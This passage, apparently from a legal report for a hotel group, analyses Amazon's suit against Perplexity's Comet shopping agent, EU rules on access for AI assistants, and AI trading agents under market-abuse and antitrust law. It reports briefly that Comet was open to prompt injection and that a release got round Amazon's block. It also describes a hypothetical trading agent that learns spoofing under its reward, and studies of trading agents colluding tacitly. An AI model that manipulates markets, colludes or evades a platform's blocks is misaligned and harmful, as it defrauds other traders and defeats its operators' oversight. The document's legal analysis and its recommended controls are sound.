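Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A shopper logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and buy a product. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that got round it within 24 hours. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent's identity and of claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details. Amazon also cited reports that Comet was open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent mistakes for instructions.

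Amazon sued four days later, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute. A civil plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. California has a similar statute.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that protects a plaintiff who will probably win) against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). On that view, a shopper cannot let an agent into her own account if the shop refuses. The order also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had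 collected (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

### Who "accesses" the shop

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

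The judges started from how the software works. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the clearest account came from a brief supporting Perplexity by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, together with Mozilla and others.

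The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". It also reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's. It therefore concluded that the shopper accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Although the California statute defines access more broadly, the claim under it failed for the same reason, because it also depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

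The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA, which is also a criminal law, could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. Courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The judges were unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm, part of which was that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

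The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the court was predicting who will win, on an early record, and left room for a different answer if the AI company controls its agent more closely or its servers contact the site directly. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for using Facebook members' accounts with their consent after Facebook told it to stop. In that case, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

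| How the agent reaches the site | Who probably accesses it under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| It works in the shopper's own browser, and the AI company only sends instructions | The shopper, as in the Comet case |
| The AI company's server logs in with the shopper's password | Possibly the AI company, since this is closer to *Power Ventures* |
| A business runs the agent on its own server and uses its own account | The business itself |

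A shopper who asks for a pair of shoes sees no difference between the cases in the first two rows, so it is odd that an AI company's liability could depend on that difference. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects this invisible distinction to produce inconsistent judgments and expensive defences.

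The hotel group is the user (the third row), so the "tool" ruling does not protect it. It has permission to enter the marketplace while its account is in good standing. But *Power Ventures* suggests that a letter from the marketplace could end that permission, and that the group would risk a CFAA claim if its agent kept logging in. Reading rivals' posted rates carries less risk. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably does not cover collecting pages that anyone can see without a password.

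### What Amazon can still use

In a footnote, the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It also left tort claims open. Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex (2026)). The court refused on 10 September.

Amazon then changed its approach. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. If Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's directly, the August ruling loses its factual basis. Before the appeal was decided, Judge Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

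Contract claims are an awkward substitute for CFAA claims. Amazon's customers have agreed to its Conditions of Use, but suing them for shopping would be unpopular, and each has caused very little loss. To reach Perplexity, Amazon has to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or bring a tort claim, for instance that Perplexity induced customers to break them. Contract claims can succeed, though. LinkedIn failed to get hiQ's scraping treated as hacking but later won a ruling that hiQ had breached its user agreement.

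A site owner can also block an agent without going to court. Amazon did that on 20 September to Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. The August ruling does not prevent such blocking, because it only protects agents from one kind of lawsuit once they have gained access and does not give them a right to that access.

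### Why US antitrust law rarely forces access

An excluded agent's maker might argue under section 2 of the Sherman Act that the platform is a monopolist shutting out a rival, but section 2 almost never obliges a firm to deal with a rival. Perplexity made a similar argument to the Ninth Circuit, saying that Amazon, which has its own shopping assistants, wanted to stifle competitors to them and keep showing customers ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

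The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecoms statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor alleged that Verizon had deliberately done this badly. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate section 2. It gave three reasons for caution. Forced sharing gives a firm less reason to build something, and gives rivals who can use it less reason to build their own. Courts would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly. And forcing competitors to negotiate with each other could help them collude, which is easy to imagine when both negotiators are agents.

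The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint pass with the fourth. It ended the arrangement and would not sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. *Trinko* put that case "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit reduced the exception to a monopolist that:

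- ends a voluntary and profitable course of dealing,
- can have no conceivable reason except to give up profit now in order to exclude competition later, and
- refuses a rival something it already sells to similar customers.

Perplexity would fail on the first point because Amazon never agreed to deal with Comet. It would also fail on the second, since Amazon needs only one conceivable reason and can cite security or advertising revenue. Perplexity would also have to prove that Amazon has monopoly power, which the FTC is trying to prove in a separate suit. The case against Facebook is a closer parallel for software. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook could lawfully have a general policy of refusing rival apps access to its programming interfaces. He found the complaint about cutting off rivals' existing access stronger, but those cutoffs had happened too long ago.

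Courts can order access as a remedy once a firm has lost on other grounds. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine. His remedy, in September 2025, bars exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. It also requires Google to give qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, some of its search index and data on how users interact with results. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a court ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside its own. Google objected that it had no duty to deal with them. The Ninth Circuit rejected this objection in 2025 because a remedy may require more than the law demands of a firm that has done nothing wrong. Epic and Google have since proposed changing the order's terms.

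These orders help agents only indirectly, because search data improves an AI assistant's answers but does not let it log in to other companies' platforms. The first order also came five years after the government sued, and Google has appealed.

### The DMA and Android

Under Article 6(7) of the EU's DMA, by contrast, a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective interoperability with the features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own services use, even if nobody has proved that it holds a monopoly.

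On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI on Google's Android, which about 60% of mobile users in the EU have. Gemini, Google's assistant, could use functions that Google kept almost entirely from rivals, such as acting inside other apps. The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups:

| Purpose | Features that rivals get | Those that may need a certificate |
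|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; a wake word that works even with the screen off | None |
| Knowing the context | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing; live input from microphone, camera, screen and speakers | The first two |
| Acting | Tasks that apps offer to assistants; screen automation; control of phone settings | All three |
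| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models; running the rival's own models; working in the background | None |

Google must open these features to rivals free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and must give rivals any new functions as soon as its own services get them. It may not reserve the features for the user's default assistant.

The Commission addresses the security problem through certification. For the five most sensitive features, Google may admit only assistants that meet objective standards on privacy, security and integrity, and it may not add commercial conditions. Independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google, and each application must get an answer within four weeks.

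| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start sharing search data |
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish final terms and start taking applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

A second decision, issued the same day, covers the search data. It concerns Article 6(11), which requires a gatekeeper's search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with competitors on fair terms. Chatbots that can search the web are eligible, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google must anonymise the data, and the decision sets a formula for its price. Google may first check whether a recipient poses a serious security or data-protection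 risk. Neither decision imposed a fine or found that Google had broken the law, but both are binding, and Google can challenge them in court.

The most important feature for shopping is screen automation. The assistant opens an app in a hidden window and operates it as a person would, while the user does something else. The Commission says that both the app and the user choose which tasks the app makes available to assistants, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. So from August 2027 a rival assistant could presumably open a supermarket's or a hotel's app and place an order even if the app's owner had built nothing for agents. The decision binds Google, though, and does not override the app owner's terms, so Amazon could still forbid agents in its contract with shoppers.

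### Where the DMA's access duties stop

Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act covers operating systems and virtual assistants, but not online marketplaces or booking sites. It therefore does not require Amazon or Booking to give other companies' shopping agents access, even though both are gatekeepers.

The hotel group has a narrower right. Under Article 6(10), Booking must give its business users, and third parties they authorise, free, continuous, real-time access to the data generated by their use of the platform. The group can therefore have its agent read its own bookings and the figures on how guests find its rooms. Article 6(9) gives guests a similar right to their own data, which an agent could collect for them. Both provisions only let the agent receive data. To change a rate or accept a booking, it must use Booking's ordinary interfaces and follow Booking's terms.

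It is also unclear when an AI agent could itself become a gatekeeper's service. The DMA applies to a closed list of service types, and a stand-alone agent could count as a virtual assistant, a search engine or neither. The Commission did not include Gemini among the Google services it designated in 2023.

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and on that basis provides access to other services or controls devices. An agent that books a taxi seems to fit this definition. Hogan Lovells' doubt about the category is reasonable for an agent that compares ten hotels and writes a summary but never sends its user to another service. The EU defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. That definition fits a chatbot answering a question from the web better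 than one filling in a form.

Whether an agent is classed as a virtual assistant or a search engine can affect whether it meets the DMA's thresholds, because the annex counts business users differently for each. For a virtual assistant it counts developers who made something accessible through the assistant, and for a search engine it counts businesses whose websites are in the index. Suppose an agent has enough monthly users to qualify, 6,000 developers have connected their apps to it, and it reads the sites of two million businesses. It would pass the threshold of 10,000 business users as a search engine but not as a virtual assistant, although the Commission could still designate it after a market investigation.

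An agent's duties under the DMA also depend on its label. A designated virtual assistant would have to open its features to rivals under Article 6(7) and let users change defaults easily. A search engine would have to share data under Article 6(11) and offer businesses fair conditions of access, which the hotel group might want more. An agent with no label would have no duties under the DMA, and an excluded hotel would need to prove dominance and abuse under Article 102 TFEU.

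The Commission could have addressed this in its review of the DMA, completed in April 2026, but the review changed no law. A new category for AI agents would need a market investigation and then legislation by Parliament and the member states, so the Commission will probably have to work with the existing categories for several years.

In its Opinion 26-A-05 of July 2026, the French competition authority found that shoppers in France could not yet buy through an agent. This gives some support to waiting, because an agent that cannot take an order looks less like a gateway between businesses and customers. But search engines do not take orders either, and a hotel can lose guests because an assistant never recommends it.

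### Meta and WhatsApp

The most developed EU case on shutting out rival agents concerns WhatsApp and does not use the DMA. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface through which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp. The new terms banned general-purpose AI assistants, which left only Meta's own. Businesses could still use AI to serve their own customers, so a hotel could keep its booking agent.

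Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its position by building its assistant into WhatsApp. It widened the case after the new terms and ordered interim measures in December (Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). Brazil's authority also obtained an exemption, and a complainant in the EU compared the speed of the two cases with the Commission's (Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*).

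The Commission opened its own case in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. It provisionally found that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that Meta refused access to infrastructure it had developed for third parties and previously opened to them (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It also considered that the market for AI assistants is growing so fast that the harm could become irreparable before a final decision.

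The middle step matters most legally. Under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant firm that has never shared a facility must do so only if rivals cannot compete without it. That would be hard to show for WhatsApp, since people can use assistants through an app or a website. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that withdrawing existing access is easier to condemn, but still names indispensability as a decisive question for the final decision. The Commission may not have to prove it. In *Alphabet* (2025), a case about an Italian car-charging app that Google had kept off its in-car system, Android Auto, the CJEU held that a refusal can be abusive even if access is not indispensable, provided the dominant firm developed the platform for others to use. But the judgment also allows a dominant firm to refuse access for genuine security reasons and, in some cases, to charge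 an appropriate fee, which helps Meta.

Steptoe also explains why the Commission did not use the DMA, even though Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp. The DMA's messaging duty concerns rival messaging services, and none of its other duties fits a request to connect an AI assistant to a business interface.

The Commission has used interim measures only once before under its current powers, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*). In 2001 the EU courts suspended its earlier measures against the data company IMS Health within months. Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over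 AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Ribera (2026), the Commission's competition chief, hopes to decide the case before then.

The case against Meta would probably fail in the United States. Meta ended a voluntary course of dealing, as the defendant did in *Aspen Skiing*, but the assistants had been using the interface for free, so it is hard to call the dealing profitable. Technical strain is also a conceivable reason for ending it.

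### Security, free-riding and investment

Security is the platforms' best argument for keeping agents out. An agent inside a customer's account can spend money and read addresses, and a malicious product page could hijack it with its own instructions. The risk is greater if the agent hides its identity, because the shop can't tell a hijacked agent from the customer. Perplexity's allegedly disguised visits are therefore hard to defend on security grounds. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing, but a court would probably be more persuaded by evidence of an actual theft.

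The counterargument is that a platform can address the risk without banning every agent. Android's certificate is a model because Google must write down its standards, outsiders help apply them, and applicants get an answer in weeks. But Google drafts the standards for its own competitors, and a requirement that sounds neutral can be one that only Gemini meets cheaply. The February 2027 consultation will be the time to object.

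The free-riding argument is that outside agents use a platform without helping to pay for it. Amazon, for example, earns money from advertising that agents don't look at. Meta said the EU order was "subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for WhatsApp's business service (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair complaint about a rule of free access, and a fee would resolve it if somebody could set the right one. Suppose an assistant earns two cents from each message and carrying it costs the platform half a cent. A fee of one cent covers the cost and leaves the assistant a profit, but a fee of five cents makes it lose money on every message and is in effect a ban. Ribera called Meta's fee economically unsustainable for competitors but did not publish the figures at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether it left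 competitors room to make a profit.

Amazon also argues that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, launched in 2025, buys from other brands' websites for its customers. The principle would be more persuasive if agents, including Amazon's, had to ask permission before using a site.

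*Trinko*'s argument that forced sharing can discourage investment is hard to settle with evidence. Google might build fewer Android features if it must share each one with rivals as soon as it launches, but rivals might build better assistants if they can use those features. Nobody has measured either effect for AI agents. The case for compulsory access is strongest where a platform let other companies in to attract them, then shut them out when it launched a competing product, because it had already found it worthwhile to build and share. That describes WhatsApp better than Amazon's shop, which never invited agents.

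### The hotel group's own website

The group will also have to decide whether to let guests' agents use its own website. It is neither a gatekeeper nor, in most places, dominant, so it may refuse agents in both the US and the EU, but doing so would mostly turn away customers. A sensible policy would admit agents that identify themselves, let them search and book at public rates, limit how often they can query prices, and ask the guest to confirm before an agent changes a booking or uses a stored card.

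On other companies' sites, the group's agent should also use the official interface where one exists, identify itself as an agent, and stop when the site's owner tells it to. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives vendors a reason to offer disguised ones. The group should refuse disguised agents, because a supplier that discovers the disguise can close the account and has a record of which company was logged in.

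## Letting an agent trade in financial markets

The hotel group's agent also hedges energy and currency costs. While a room rate mostly affects people who might book the room, an order on an exchange can affect everyone trading there, because other traders can see it and may change their prices in response, even if it never executes. Financial law therefore regulates orders as well as completed trades. A firm can break these rules without contacting a rival, and the EU requires tests and controls before an algorithm sends its first order.

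The applicable law depends mainly on where the contract trades. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 covers instruments traded on EU venues even when the order comes from outside the EU, so it applies when the agent in Virginia buys French power futures on a European exchange. In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the securities laws, which cover shares. A separate EU regulation covers contracts for physical delivery of electricity in the EU and has its own ban on manipulation.

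### Intent in the US, effect in the EU

Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, usually to move the price. *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (2024) contrasts the US Commodity Exchange Act, which has a specific offence of bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before execution, with EU law, which treats spoofing as one form of market manipulation.

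The CFTC said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a purpose of inducing others to trade, while the general anti-fraud rules of the SEC and CFTC can also cover reckless conduct.

In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the futures trader Michael Coscia, the first criminal conviction for spoofing. His software placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones before they could execute. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders executed, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The software's programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. If an agent learned the same pattern by itself, there would be no such request to use as evidence.

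Article 12(1)(a) of the Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation by its effect. It covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that is likely to hold a price at an artificial level. It does not mention what the trader knew or wanted. This looks deliberate, because the provisions on spreading rumours and misreporting benchmarks apply only if the person "knew or ought to have known" that the information was false.

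A firm can defend itself under Article 12(1)(a) by proving that it had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that the national authority has formally accepted, but authorities have accepted very few. The EU's companion directive on criminal penalties covers only intentional manipulation, but administrative fines can still be heavy. The maximum fine that national authorities can impose on a company must be at least 15% of its yearly turnover. For the hotel group, that is €2.7 billion, compared with €1.8 billion for a cartel.

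### An agent that learns to cancel

Suppose the group needs ten power futures, each covering 720 megawatt-hours (MWh). The agent can buy them immediately at €80.40 per MWh. Instead it offers to buy ten at €80.00 and enters sell orders for 200 contracts at €80.60.

| Orders in the book | Before | After the agent's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at €80.60 | 40 | 240 |
| Sell at €80.40 | 30 | 30 |
| Buy at €80.00 | 30 | 40 |
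| Buy at €79.80 | 40 | 40 |

Supply now looks almost four times as large as before. Other traders expect the price to fall and sell at €80.00, which completes the agent's purchase. The agent then cancels the 200 sell orders. The group saves €0.40 on each of 7,200 MWh, or €2,880.

Nobody programmed the agent to do this. The group rewarded it for cheap hedges, and it tried many combinations of orders and repeated the ones that came before cheap purchases.

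A US enforcer would struggle to prove spoofing the first time, because the staff wanted cheap hedges and didn't know about the sell orders. If the agent runs on a language model, its notes may contain a plan to cancel the sell orders once the purchase goes through, and the enforcer would present that plan as evidence of the group's intent. The group would reply that the agent is its tool, so it is responsible for the agent's conduct, but the agent's plan doesn't show what the group intended. US courts have not settled whether such a plan can prove intent. The group's position gets much worse once someone on its staff has learned of the pattern from a surveillance alert.

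An EU authority would look at the orders. The group had no reason to sell 200 contracts, its sell orders were 20 times the size of its purchase, and they were cancelled as soon as it had bought. Article 12(2)(c) lists algorithmic orders and cancellations that create a misleading signal. The group could argue that the signal was true while it lasted, since anyone could have bought at €80.60. That argument fails if the agent repeats the pattern hundreds of times and almost never sells.

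| What the group's staff knew | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| They designed the pattern | Spoofing, possibly a crime | Manipulation, possibly a crime |
| The agent learned it and nobody noticed | Spoofing is hard to prove; a fraud claim needs at least recklessness | Probably manipulation |
| They saw an alert and left the agent running | Strong evidence of intent | Manipulation, with a stronger case for a high fine |

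EU law still refers to intent in places. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) update the official examples of manipulation and describe spoofing as orders "with no intention to be executed". A firm could cite that phrase, but the examples are indicators and cannot narrow Article 12. Under the update, in force since 5 August according to A&O Shearman, authorities may also examine periods shorter or longer than a trading day, particularly for algorithmic trading. Shorter periods make it easier to catch patterns that last a few seconds.

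An effect-based rule could also catch honest traders, such as market makers, which constantly offer both to buy and to sell and cancel most of their orders because prices move. Their best protection is a record of trading at the prices they quote.

### Can trading agents learn to collude?

Traders who know more than the market collude by trading less. Suppose two funds both know that a share is worth €12 more than its current price, and the price rises by €1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

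| Orders | Price rises by | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys 4,000 (competitive) | €8 | €16,000 each |
| Each buys 3,000 (cartel) | €6 | €18,000 each |
| One buys 4,500, the other 3,000 | €7.50 | €20,250 and €13,500 |

The cartel earns 12.5% more, and each fund has an incentive to cheat. The price is also further from the share's true value, so people who sell to the funds get less, and anyone who relies on the price is worse informed.

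In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning programs into a richer version of this market. It includes "noise traders", whose random trades hide what the informed traders know, and investors who buy whenever the price falls below its usual level, whatever the reason. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of the informed and random orders. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and each run continued until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

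With little random trading, the programs reached about 75% of the extra profit available to a cartel and earned about 10% more than competitive traders. To find out why, the economists disturbed the price. The programs ignored a small disturbance, but after a larger one they traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cost them all money, and then returned to restrained trading. When the economists hid the previous round's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it.

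When there was a lot of random trading, the programs did not react to such a push, yet they still earned more than competitive traders. A program that trades heavily will sometimes lose a lot through bad luck. It then gives heavy trading a low score and stops doing it, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

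In October 2026, Tran and Yu applied their test for punishment in pricing markets, described earlier, to trading. Their Q-learning traders also held back, but a trader that stopped holding back gained an amount equal to 23% of a round's competitive profit, and its rival did not respond. When there was less random trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. These results contradict Dou and colleagues' theory less than they seem to, because it predicts punishment only in markets with many investors who ignore information, and Tran and Yu's market has none.

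Language models showed even less sign of forming a cartel. Tran and Yu trained a small model by letting it trade against copies of itself, and it learned to order exactly the value shown in its prompt. In one market this strategy earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when it had no rival. Models without this training earned the competitive profit or less, and none punished a rival unless told to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

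Many of these models barely adjusted their trading to the amount of random trading, which can make them look as if they are colluding. In the example above, if more random trading halves the effect of each order on the price, the competitive order rises from 4,000 shares to 8,000 and the cartel's from 3,000 to 6,000. A fund that keeps buying 4,000 shares is then trading less than a cartel member would, so an exchange that screened only for low trading would flag it even though its behavior hasn't changed.

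In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion" for such results, arguing that there can be no secret agreements without agreements. He is right about the legal meaning, but the investors on the other side lose the same money whatever economists call it. A better reason for caution is that both studies used simplified markets without order books, and Dou and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept, so neither shows that trading agents collude on real exchanges.

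### What antitrust law adds

Market-abuse law does little to restrict agents that simply trade less. Not placing an order sends no false signal, and no rule requires a fund to trade on everything it knows. The closest EU provision covers people "acting in collaboration" to dominate supply or demand, but two programs that never communicate would hardly qualify. Antitrust law has the same gap, because such programs have made no agreement and had no contact.

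Antitrust law helps most when traders communicate. In 2019 the European Commission fined five banks €1.07 billion because their currency traders had exchanged sensitive information and sometimes coordinated trades in online chatrooms. The traders dealt in spot currency (currency for immediate delivery), which the Market Abuse Regulation does not generally cover. Competition law still applies where the regulation does, so a firm can be liable under both.

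In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), a case about how banks sold newly listed shares, the US Supreme Court held that securities law blocks antitrust claims that are clearly incompatible with it. Judges have been less willing to find that the Commodity Exchange Act blocks antitrust claims, so these claims, which carry treble damages, are a bigger risk in futures and currencies than in shares.

Letting trading agents message each other would bring them much closer to liability. When Tran and Yu let traders running on a small open model send one message per round, 79–84% of the messages proposed acting together. No trader threatened punishment and the trading did not become a cartel, but under EU law such a message could be the contact that a concerted practice requires. Dou and colleagues compare traders who rely on similar AI models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. As a legal claim, that goes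 too far, because a shared model does not by itself prove an agreement among the traders.

### Controls, and what regulators say about AI

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that trade with algorithms to have risk controls, test their systems, monitor trading and notify the authorities. A detailed standard, RTS 6, also requires a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's open orders on every venue at once.

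The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets supervisor, interprets these rules in a non-binding briefing (ESMA, 2026). It counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a person approves every order. Software that only points out an opportunity falls outside the rules, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either.

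ESMA expects firms to consider retesting after they retrain a model, and warns that many small changes can add up to a material one. A firm that buys its algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and must be able to stop it without the vendor's consent. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but says firms should cover it in their annual self-assessments.

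The hotel group is not an investment firm and would normally trade through a broker. If the broker gives it direct electronic access to an exchange, the broker alone must ensure that the group's agent meets the requirements. The group will therefore find most of these rules in its contract with the broker.

US law also puts the main controls on brokers. The SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires them to block orders that exceed set limits or look erroneous. Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, was the first firm penalized under the rule. It was penalized even though it had not tried to mislead anyone, so intent matters less in US law when the question is whether a broker's controls worked. In 2020 the CFTC, which regulates futures, dropped a plan to regulate algorithmic traders directly and told exchanges to prevent disruption instead.

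US agencies have mostly responded to AI by pointing to existing rules. Dou and colleagues recount that Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, warned that high-frequency trading machines already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest between brokers and customers when brokers use predictive software, but withdrew it in June 2025. CFTC staff advised in December 2024 that firms using AI must still comply with the Commodity Exchange Act. None of the US measures requires anyone to test whether trading agents collude.

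### Checks before the agent trades

The law requires only the broker to carry out some of these checks, but the group should complete all of them before its agent trades in the US or the EU.

1. **Limit what it can trade.** The agent should buy only up to the group's forecast need and sell only what it holds. It then could not have placed the 200 sell orders.
2. **Set limits outside the agent.** Software that the agent cannot change should cap the price, size and value of each order and the number of messages per minute.
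3. **Test it in a simulated order book.** The group should compare how often small and large orders execute on each side, and investigate if large orders regularly disappear after a small purchase. The broker must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.
4. **Rehearse the kill function.** Staff should cancel every open order on every venue without help from the vendor.
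5. **Watch for patterns and act on alerts.** Somebody must have the authority to stop the agent immediately, since leaving it running after an alert could supply the intent that a US case otherwise lacks.
6. **Block messages to other traders.** The agent needs to reach the broker and the exchange, and nobody else.

The group should also keep the trading agent separate from the one that handles bookings. Suppose a bank reserves 40 rooms for its takeover team beside the head office of a small listed company. An agent that had access to this booking and invested the group's spare cash in shares could commit insider dealing. Article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation protects a firm whose internal barriers kept the information from the "natural person" who decided on the trade, and a similar US rule refers to the "individual" who did. Neither rule was written for decisions made by software, so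 the group can rely on them more confidently if the trading agent never had access to the bookings.

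## Where the US and EU liability theories conflict

The hotel group has to obey both US and EU law. Where the two reach the same result by different reasoning, this causes it little difficulty. Where one is stricter, the group can follow the stricter rule everywhere. In a true conflict that doesn't work, because a step the group takes to comply with one system raises its liability under the other.

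### Four pricing cases under both systems

| What the hotels' agents do | US, section 1 | EU, Article 101 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a vendor that pools their unpublished data | Probably enough to reach discovery; the plaintiff must then prove an understanding among the hotels | Concerted practice if a hotel knew of the pooling, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk | Similar result, easier to prove in the EU |
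| Share a vendor that keeps each hotel's data separate | Lawful unless the hotels agreed to adopt it together | Usually lawful; riskier if the hotels share a pricing rule or the tool urges increases | EU stricter |
| Exchange messages about future prices | Illegal if the messages amount to an agreement | Illegal even if only one side discloses its plans and the other accepts them | EU stricter |
| Only react to public prices | Lawful | Lawful, apart from price signals that do not help customers | Same result |

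Pooled data matters in both systems. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes the split between the US appeals courts to how well the guests had alleged pooling. US and EU law differ mainly over what a hotel must have known or foreseen. If its manager never read the contract clause that lets the vendor combine clients' data, a US plaintiff would struggle to show that the manager consciously joined a plan with other hotels, but an EU authority could argue that the hotel should have foreseen the pooling.

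If the vendor keeps each hotel's data separate, US law favours the hotels, as the Las Vegas case and Yardi's victory in California show. In Europe, the law firm Freshfields advises companies to ask whether a shared algorithm's design could align prices by itself. That advice is a forecast, and no EU court has condemned a shared design alone. The risk is clearer if the hotels apply a common pricing rule, which the Commission's guidelines treat as a likely infringement.

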